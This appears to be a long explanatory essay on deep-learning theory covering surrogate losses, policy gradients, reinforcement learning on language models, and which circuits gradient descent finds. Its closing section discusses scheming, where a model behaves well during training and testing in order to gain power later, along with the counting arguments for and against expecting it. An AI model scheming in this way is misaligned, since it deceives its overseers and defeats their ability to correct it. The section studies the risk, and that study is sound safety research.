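Pretrained weights can help because of how they are arranged, not only because they have a better scale than random ones. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) took transformers pretrained on sequences generated by simple rules and shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On addition and on a retrieval task, shuffling greatly reduced the benefit of pretraining.

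The best starting weights also depend on the task the network will learn next. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), transformers trained from scratch averaged between 11.3% and 82.7% accuracy on four algorithmic tasks. Networks pretrained on a single type of generated sequence did poorly on at least one. Combining the attention layers of one pretrained network with the remaining layers of another gave strong results on all four.

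Some pretrained layers were a worse starting point than random weights. For computer code, keeping only the pretrained attention layers and giving the other layers fresh random weights worked better than keeping the whole pretrained network. For ordinary language, it was better to keep the other layers and randomise the attention layers. Long earlier training can also make a network slower to learn new tasks, as it did in the experiments on loss of plasticity.

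Pretraining on text should not help gradient descent find a random hidden parity with balanced inputs, because the bound on the population gradient also applies to pretrained weights. Fine-tuning failed in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, which is consistent with this. Training on unbalanced examples of the same parity is different, because the resulting weights contain information about S.

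### Tasks called unlearnable

Researchers have sometimes called a task unlearnable too early because experiments failed. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) proposed dividing polynomials in modular arithmetic into those that networks can learn and those they cannot. It reported that networks failed on the second group regardless of architecture or training strategy.

Saxena and colleagues later achieved more than 95% accuracy on functions outside the proposed learnable class, such as (a₁ + … + a₁₆)² + a₁ modulo 257. They used a transformer, represented numbers as points on a circle, and changed both the training data and the loss, so it is unclear which change mattered most. But when the task was to multiply 16 numbers, the share of answers that were off by at most 1% of the modulus fell from 98% for a modulus of 257 to 3% for a modulus of 3,329.

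Proofs that a task is hard can also depend on the input distribution. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the bound on the gradient to many other families of targets and loss functions, but not to carefully tuned inputs. It notes that people can sometimes calculate examples with favourable inputs from ordinary ones, as in recent attacks on an encryption problem called learning with errors.

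Parity allows this as well. Multiplying two inputs position by position, and multiplying their labels, gives another correctly labelled example. Repeating this in the right order can produce examples with a single −1, whose labels show whether that position belongs to S. But this procedure is Gaussian elimination, so whoever prepares the data this way has already found S.

Choosing the training inputs does not help a network learn pseudorandom functions, because their standard definition already allows for an attacker who chooses which inputs to have labelled. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient curriculum or pretraining designed without the secret key can teach a network to predict such a function on random inputs.

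## What happens when the objective is not differentiable or rewards are rare?

The general claim assumes a differentiable objective. But people usually want a classifier to be accurate or a program to pass its tests, and neither result changes smoothly with the weights. Researchers can nearly always construct a smooth substitute, but its gradient may not contain any information.

### Surrogate losses

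Suppose a network labels an image "cat" whenever its output is above zero, and its output for one image is 0.3. A tiny change to the weights might move the output to 0.3001, but the label stays the same. Accuracy is constant almost everywhere and jumps when an output crosses zero. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero wherever it exists, as with a staircase activation function.

Engineers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that tends to fall as accuracy rises. For classification, this is usually cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every label, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct one. If the network gives a wrong label the highest probability, p is at most ½ and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. This means the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees an error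 rate below 1.5%. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) justifies surrogate losses by upper bounds of this kind.

When the loss cannot get close to zero, the bound says little, and the surrogate can even favour the less accurate model. Take a model with a single weight w that gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). It has four training examples, all labelled +1. Three have x = 1 and the fourth has x = −10. Any positive w gets three of them right and any negative w gets only one right. The total cross-entropy is

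3 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^(10w))

which is lowest at about w = −0.16. Gradient descent therefore settles on an accuracy of 25% when 75% is available, because the one distant example outweighs the other three.

A more flexible model could fit all four examples, which would remove the conflict. With two labels, minimising a surrogate over all possible functions yields the most accurate classifier if the surrogate is convex and slopes downwards at zero (*Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, 2019). Real networks only approximate that minimum, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that engineers mostly judge surrogate losses by trial and error.

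### The policy gradient

Another approach is to sample the network's answer from its output probabilities and maximise its average accuracy. This average is smooth because the probabilities are. *On Expected Accuracy* (2019) reports experiments in which training on this average gave accuracy comparable to or better than training with cross-entropy.

The same idea works for any reward. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

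J = Σ R(y) p(y)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient is ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y). By the chain rule, ∇ln p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇ln p(y) = E[R(y) ∇ln p(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The formula contains no derivative of R, so the reward can be a test result, a win at chess or a person's verdict. To estimate the gradient, we sample outputs from the model, score them and average R(y) ∇ln p(y), using backpropagation to compute ∇ln p(y).

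So requiring a smooth objective excludes almost nothing, since random outputs make any reward smooth on average. But suppose that only one output is correct, that it earns a reward of 1, and that the model produces it with probability p. The policy gradient is then p∇ln p, while training on the correct output with cross-entropy follows ∇ln p. The policy gradient is smaller by a factor of p because the model has to find the correct output by sampling.

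### When no attempt succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability one in a million, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains no success with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

Every reward in such a batch is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero. The formula still gives the right gradient on average, but the model needs about a million attempts to produce one informative example. Probabilities this small are common in long tasks. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts.

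Many developers of language models use a version of the policy gradient called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the update replaces each answer's reward with its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest questions, from which the model has most to learn, therefore contribute nothing.

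*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrated this with a simple puzzle. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. When the graph had three short paths, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started with a success rate of about 20%, and reinforcement learning taught it to solve the puzzle. With ten paths of ten points each, it never produced a correct answer during training.

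### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A pretrained language model can solve many problems on at least some attempts, so reinforcement learning has successes to reward. Developers ask the model to solve mathematics or programming problems and reward it when a program confirms the final answer. This training makes models much better at such problems. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether it teaches them anything new or only raises the frequency of answers they could already produce.

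The dispute depends on how models score on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often should therefore raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems:

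| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The 7B model trained by reinforcement learning was almost three times as reliable as the original but solved fewer problems overall. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given.

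One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another AI model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its original version for up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set that included a lot of physics. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and manually checked some of the hardest solved problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems.

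*Steepest Paths First* (2026) suggests that both sides were partly right. Before reinforcement learning, the model it tested answered 48% of 50 hard problems correctly at least once, but gave valid reasoning for only 16%. When the researchers let this model reason at length, with the same limit as the trained model, its success rates over many attempts came close to the trained model's. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from differences in how the models were tested.

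Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated these effects in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Some of the improvement came from finishing before the length limit, and some from being right more often on problems the original model could already solve. Solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

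All 20 models had started from versions that could already reason at length, which may leave less for reinforcement learning to add. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested much less developed models by training a language model with a billion weights from scratch and applying reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. It also substantially raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When they first trained the model on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

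Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss of breadth comes from the earlier training on solutions. That cannot explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. The two studies' tests also differ in the number of attempts, and in Yue and colleagues' tests the original model often caught up only after tens or hundreds. Sixteen attempts may likewise be too few to show whether the original model would catch up in *KARL* (2026), where a search agent's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16.

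Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine familiar steps. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer pretrained on known rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers could check every step it had learned. After training with a reward only for the final answer, the transformer could solve problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn new skills by combining old ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights correctly solved 40% of three-part problems after training on ordinary problems, and 69% after training that included two-part problems.

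If practice on short problems raises a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step problem rises from about one in a million to about 36%. Without learning any new step, the model can now solve a problem it would almost certainly not have solved in a few hundred attempts. Problems that require a different strategy are harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy on problems that needed a new approach stayed near zero.

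A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so there is no sharp line between a new ability and a very rare one. A solution with probability 10⁻⁵ has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training makes it common, it will look like a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though the model could in principle have produced it before. In practice, a network can learn a task from rewards only if at least one attempt earns a reward during training.

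### How to get the first successes

One remedy for rare rewards is to reward partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in a programming language they invented, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of tests a program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions.

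Training succeeded when it began with partial rewards and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is one of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning teaching a model to solve problems it had previously failed. The method assumes that programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial score rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution.

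A designer who knows the correct output can also reward answers that resemble it, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes. When nobody knows the correct output, some methods instead score each intermediate step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh found that these methods failed on the large graphs, because no continuation succeeded and every step got the same score. They then had a more capable model, which could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs, score the steps. This produced a signal, but the model in training often ended up repeating words or characters.

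Adding easier problems worked without any change to the algorithm. When half of the training puzzles had five paths of five points, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones too. But the easier problems had to require the same skill. When they had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and stop, and when the paths had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither strategy helped on the large graphs. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, practice on recognising patterns likewise prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult practice on comparing numbers did not. As with curricula in supervised learning, someone has to find suitable easier problems.

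Demonstrations avoid the search for a first success, but they require a teacher that can already solve the problem. Cai and colleagues found which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve before applying reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The average pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

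Exploration bonuses reward a learner for trying something different. They help if varied attempts are likely to include a success. Prakash and Buvanesh tested a related method, which encourages variety by training a model to get at least one of several attempts right, but it also failed on the large graphs. Variety helps little when successes are too rare and near misses get no reward. For example, a learner that never repeats a guess still needs about 5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average to guess a 40-bit password.

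### Evolution strategies

Some methods optimise a network without backpropagation. Evolution strategies make many copies of the network, add a different random change to the weights of each, and score the copies on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the update as an average of the random changes, weighted by how well each copy scored. If εᵢ is the random change to copy i and zᵢ is its score, standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the new weights are

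θ + (α/n) × (z₁ε₁ + … + zₙεₙ)

where θ is the old weights, n is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The method only has to run the networks, so the score need not be differentiable. It can also depend on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses this to train a model to judge its own knowledge, which requires comparing its answer to a question with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

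Although they calculate no derivatives, evolution strategies approximately follow a gradient. Let F(θ) be the score, and suppose the random changes have size σ. The gradient of the average score of the changed networks is

E[F(θ + σε) ε]/σ

where ε is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. This is the policy-gradient formula with random weights in place of random outputs. The averaging smooths the jumps in accuracy, just as random outputs do.

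The estimate is very noisy for a large network. If the score is roughly linear over such small changes, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about n divided by the number of weights. For 1,000 copies of a network with a billion weights, that is one in a million. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, still used the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Many researchers had thought the noise would prevent it from working at this scale. A likely reason it worked is that many different small changes can improve a pretrained model on a given task. The result does not show that evolution strategies could train such a model from random weights.

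They also need the copies' scores to differ. If every copy fails at every problem, all the scores are equal and the update is zero. For hidden parity with balanced inputs, each copy's score is an average over examples, so Kearns's limit on statistical queries also applies, unless the scores are precise enough to reveal individual examples.

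## Which of the circuits that fit the data does gradient descent find?

When training succeeds, many other settings of the weights would usually have fitted the examples just as well. Some memorise the examples, and others compute the underlying rule, sometimes in quite different ways. Since all of them fit the examples, which one training finds must also depend on the network, its starting weights or the training procedure. The mechanism inside a network that computes its output is called a circuit, and researchers have studied which circuit training finds most closely in modular addition.

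### Modular addition

Here the network has to add two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, modulo p. With p = 12, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

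By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned a method based on trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The middle layers combine the points for a and b using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last layer then computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This value is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

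A single frequency k barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too large scores only 1.4. The loss rose significantly when the researchers removed any one of these frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except these five.

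### From memorisation to a general circuit

Nanda and colleagues used the same idea to follow the two solutions during training. The loss without the five frequencies showed how much the network relied on memorisation, and the loss with only those frequencies showed how well the trigonometric circuit worked by itself. Training had three stages:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the examples without using the five frequencies.
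- Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit gradually formed, though the loss on new pairs hardly changed.
- Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell.

The network thus built most of the circuit before its accuracy noticeably improved. Networks learning sparse parities make similar hidden progress.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, seems to be the main cause of the switch. Once the network has memorised the examples, the loss is close to zero and its gradient is weak. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights down, and the trigonometric circuit needs less total weight than the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took much longer to grok when weight decay was weaker. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*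 (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the wave patterns form.

With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the losses on training and new pairs fell together. This is probably because memorising more examples takes more weight, while the trigonometric circuit stays the same size.

### Starting weights choose the frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the frequencies the network uses to its starting weights. Weight decay does not explain why it uses those frequencies and not others. The researchers trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU units on all the pairs for p = 23. Each unit's weights began as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies and ended as a clean wave of a single frequency.

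Within each unit, the frequencies grow at different rates until one dominates. Let φ be the phase of a wave in the unit's incoming weights, and ψ the phase of the matching wave in its outgoing weights. The wave's growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ), and training gradually moves 2φ − ψ towards zero. A frequency that starts out large and with 2φ − ψ near zero therefore grows faster and faster and comes to dominate the unit. The proof covers the early part of training, with very small starting weights and units that square their input.

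One unit cannot solve the task alone, because its output also contains unwanted waves. In a wide network, the units' phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted waves cancel. In an idealised case, He and colleagues calculated that the remaining output has a peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. When they held out a quarter of the pairs, the network first memorised the training pairs using a noisy version of these waves. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose.

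### Two circuits for the same task

Networks that answer every question correctly can still use different circuits. The circuit found by Nanda and colleagues adds angles, so Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In some of their own networks, trained with p = 59, they found another circuit, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which is

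cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on, regardless of which side of the centre it is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, since |z| = [z]₊ + [−z]₊. The Clock instead has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which an attention layer can do.

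The Pizza works poorly when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

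Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention layer could respond to its input. Networks mostly learned the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they mostly learned the Clock, probably because extra width makes the ReLU layers more powerful.

Training did not always produce one of these two circuits. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how those circuits function.

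### Do random weights already favour simple rules?

These experiments show what influences the choice in one task, but not why networks so often learn a general rule. One possible explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple rules. Any reasonable way of finding a fit would then probably find a good one, and gradient descent would have almost no role in the choice. "Volume" refers to how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution occupies.

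Simple functions can occupy more space because they leave more of the weights free. Suppose a network computes a simple function whenever 30 bits of its weights have the right values, whatever the other bits are. A random draw then produces this function with probability at least 2⁻³⁰. With seven inputs of +1 or −1, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so the average probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The simple function is therefore at least 2⁹⁸ times more likely than the average function.

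Researchers can test the hypothesis by guess and check, which means redrawing all of a network's weights at random until it fits the training data. Experiments with this method have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang and others found guess and check did about as well as gradient descent on new examples, and improved as the networks got wider. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent.

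### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues studied the question mathematically in a simpler model, which reconstructs a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning a few patterns determine all of it. In a table of rank one, for instance, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 2, its next number must be 4. The model represents the table as a product of several matrices, which correspond to the layers of a network.

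For a fixed number of layers, they proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. When very wide random matrices are multiplied together, the entries of the resulting table behave like independent random numbers, so knowing that three entries are 1, 2 and 2 gives no information about the fourth. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the advantage over a random draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

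Gradient descent still works in wide networks. For two layers without an activation function, an earlier theorem guarantees that it reconstructs the table from a small random start if the measurements are suitable. This works because each pattern in the table grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to how strongly the data support it. Suppose two patterns start at 0.001 and grow at rates of 1 and ½ times their current size. When the first reaches 1, the second is still only about 0.03. Gradient descent can therefore fit the data with a few strong patterns before the others have grown much, and this preference for low rank does not come from the random weights.

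Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, 20 layers stretch it more than 3,000 times as much. This makes the product close to rank one, so random weights already tend to produce simple tables. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a target of rank one and layers without activation functions, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers.

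Their experiments on 5 × 5 tables agreed with both theorems. But the theorem on width does not cover ReLUs, and guess and check with ReLUs needed too many draws to test. The theorem also fixes in advance how closely the model must fit the data, so it leaves open whether a stricter requirement would help. Even so, the results rule out the volume hypothesis as a complete explanation, because in some cases gradient descent generalises while most of the weight settings that fit the data do not.

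### What hidden parity adds

Hidden parity shows a difference in the other direction. With unlimited time, guess and check would learn it, although gradient descent does not.

Suppose that B bits are enough to specify weights that compute the correct parity, so a random draw of the weights computes it with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ. A network that is less than 90% accurate fits n random examples with a probability below 0.9ⁿ. If n = 7B, then 0.9ⁿ is much smaller than 2⁻ᴮ, and nearly all the draws that fit the data are at least 90% accurate. For 100 inputs, a network with about 10,000 weights can compute any parity, and 30 bits per weight is more than enough precision if the weights come from a suitable range. B is then about 300,000, and about two million examples are enough. However, finding a fit might take 2 to the power 300,000 draws, so drawing weights at random is not a practical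 way to learn parity.

Which solution gradient descent finds therefore depends on whether training can reach it, as well as on how typical it is of the solutions that fit. One explanation is that gradient descent finds only circuits it can build from parts, where each part reduces the loss before the rest are in place. A hidden parity has no such parts, since every wrong guess at S is equally bad. But in modular addition, a single circle already gives a third of the answers, and each further circle helps. Staircase functions are learnable for the same reason.

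This explanation needs some qualifications. Networks can learn sparse parities even though no part of the solution improves accuracy by itself, because the gradient contains a weak signal about which inputs matter. The parts of a circuit therefore have to show up in the gradient, but they don't each have to improve accuracy. The starting weights can also provide the parts, as weights of +1 and −1 do for the parity of all the inputs. In the grokking experiments, the general circuit grew after the training loss was already close to zero, so whether a path leads downhill must depend on weight decay as well as the training loss.

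### Training as a search for programs

A broader hypothesis is that deep learning is an efficient search for short programs that explain the data. This view is common among researchers at AI companies and those who study the internal workings of networks. Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal version of such a search, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count most. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time.

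On this view, a network generalises when it finds a short program and memorises when there is none to find, as with random labels. In modular addition, the clearest example, weight decay replaces a large lookup table with a compact procedure. There is also evidence from realistic networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and others found that an image classifier detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which it builds from detectors for simpler shapes. The same simple detectors contribute to many categories, much as a program reuses its subroutines.

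The hypothesis has two large gaps. The first is that it is unclear what a program in a network is. Programs are discrete, while weights change continuously, so a network can move gradually from a lookup table to a trigonometric circuit with no point where one program becomes the other. Researchers have also fully decoded very few networks. Supporters reply that a program may be present in a form that current tools cannot read, just as someone who measured the transistors in a games console would struggle to identify the game it was running. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

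The second gap is that the hypothesis does not yet explain how gradient descent finds the programs. A preference for short programs is not enough, since hidden parities have short programs too. Supporters suggest that simple programs may lie on the way to more complex ones in the space of weights, so that gradient descent can build the complex ones step by step. This would fit the results on parity and staircases, but nobody has defined precisely when one program lies on the way to another. The results on tree tensor networks also show that gradient descent can fail to find a program for reasons other than bad local minima.

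### Networks found by other methods

We can also learn which solutions gradient descent tends to find by comparing them with those of a different search method. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley did this with small networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. Some of the networks were evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site produced random variations of the networks behind them. The researchers then used SGD to train networks of the same design to draw the same pictures.

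The evolved and SGD-trained networks produced nearly identical outputs, but their internal representations were very different. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest stayed intact. In the SGD-trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because it handles related parts of the picture separately, and entangled, because unrelated parts affect each other.

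This counts against the idea that gradient descent automatically finds the neatest program. But the comparison involved only a few pictures, and the methods differed in their targets as well as in how they changed the weights. The evolved networks passed through a long series of simpler pictures that people had found interesting, while SGD trained on the finished picture from the start. The tidy structure may have come more from these intermediate pictures than from evolution itself.

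### Circuits that gradient descent misses

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) compared gradient descent with a method that searches directly for small logic circuits. Each unit in their networks outputs the sign of its weighted sum w·x, either +1 or −1. The squares of its m weights must add up to m, and |w·x| must be at least √(m/σ), where the researchers choose σ.

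This condition forces the circuit to be sparse. If a unit's output depends on n of its inputs, some combination of those inputs makes the sum no larger than √(m/n). With σ = 3, a unit that receives every combination of its relevant inputs can therefore depend on at most three of them. Such a unit can copy one input, compute the AND or OR of two, or take a majority vote of three, and it can reverse the sign of any input.

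The search starts by giving every unit a copy of its weights, inputs and output for each training example. One set of conditions requires each copy to satisfy the threshold rule. Another requires a unit's weights to be the same in all its copies, and its output to equal the input it supplies to other units. At each step, the algorithm finds nearby settings that satisfy the first set and nearby settings that satisfy the second, then uses the difference between them to calculate its next move. This difference can grow as well as shrink, which helps the search get out of dead ends.

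Elser and Lal tested this on random five-layer circuits with 32 input bits and 32 output bits. They gave the new method examples of inputs and outputs but not the wiring. With 256 or more examples, its accuracy on new inputs approached 100% within a million steps. A standard ReLU network trained by gradient descent for a million steps showed no sign of approaching that accuracy. By their estimate, specifying such a circuit takes about 1,868 bits, and each example provides 10.6 or 14.2 bits depending on the type of circuit. So 176 or 132 examples should be enough in principle, and the new method did not need many more.

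They also tried rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. For a row of 16 cells, their method learned the rule from about 96 examples. Gradient descent also learned it, from 96 or 128 examples, when the loss included a penalty that encouraged sparse weights. As in grokking, it fitted the training examples first and abruptly found the rule much later, after the penalty had slowly fallen. When the network had to predict two steps ahead, gradient descent struggled to fit even the training examples.

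The new method has an advantage in this comparison because its conditions allow only sparse circuits like those that generated the data. Elser and Lal tried to give gradient descent a similar advantage on the logic circuits with a sparsity penalty and with hard limits on the number of weights, but neither helped. They did not test networks designed to learn logic gates, so a better gradient method might succeed. They show that ordinary gradient descent can miss a small circuit even when the examples contain enough information to identify it and another practical method finds it.

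### Counting possible goals

Which solution training selects also matters in AI safety. Evan Hubinger, in 2022, and Joe Carlsmith, in 2023, considered whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. One argument for expecting this is based on counting the goals a model could have. A capable model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well while people are testing it, but its developers intended only a few goals. If many more of the goals that fit the training data lead to scheming than do not, training seems likely to produce a schemer.

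Carlsmith relied on a weaker version. He took the possibility seriously because there are many such goals, but he did not treat every goal as equally likely. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train models capable of it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Modular addition illustrates their point. For p = 113, training on 30% of the pairs leaves about 8,900 others, each with 113 possible answers. So 113 to the power of about 8,900 functions fit the training data, and only one of them is correct everywhere. A function chosen at random from these would on average get less than 1% of the new pairs right, yet the trained network got nearly all of them right.

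Hubinger replied that the count should cover weight settings or programs instead of functions. Simple rules then account for a much larger share of the count, so successful generalisation is unsurprising. But a simple goal that leads to scheming might account for a large share too.

Evidence from small networks suggests that even this better count can mispredict whether gradient descent will generalise. In the wide models that Alexander and colleagues studied, gradient descent generalises even though most of the weight settings that fit the data do not. With hidden parity and enough examples, most of the settings that fit do generalise, but gradient descent does not find them. A forecast of a model's goals would therefore also have to consider which goals training can build up gradually and what else favours one goal over another, such as weight decay or the network's design.

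Belrose and Pope's objection weakens one argument for expecting schemers, but it does not show that training favours the intended goals. Good behaviour in tests does not show this either, because different circuits can give the same answers on every test, as the Clock and the Pizza do. Researchers could tell those two apart by examining the networks' internal calculations, but they already knew that the task was modular addition. Nobody has yet identified the goals of a large language model with comparable precision.
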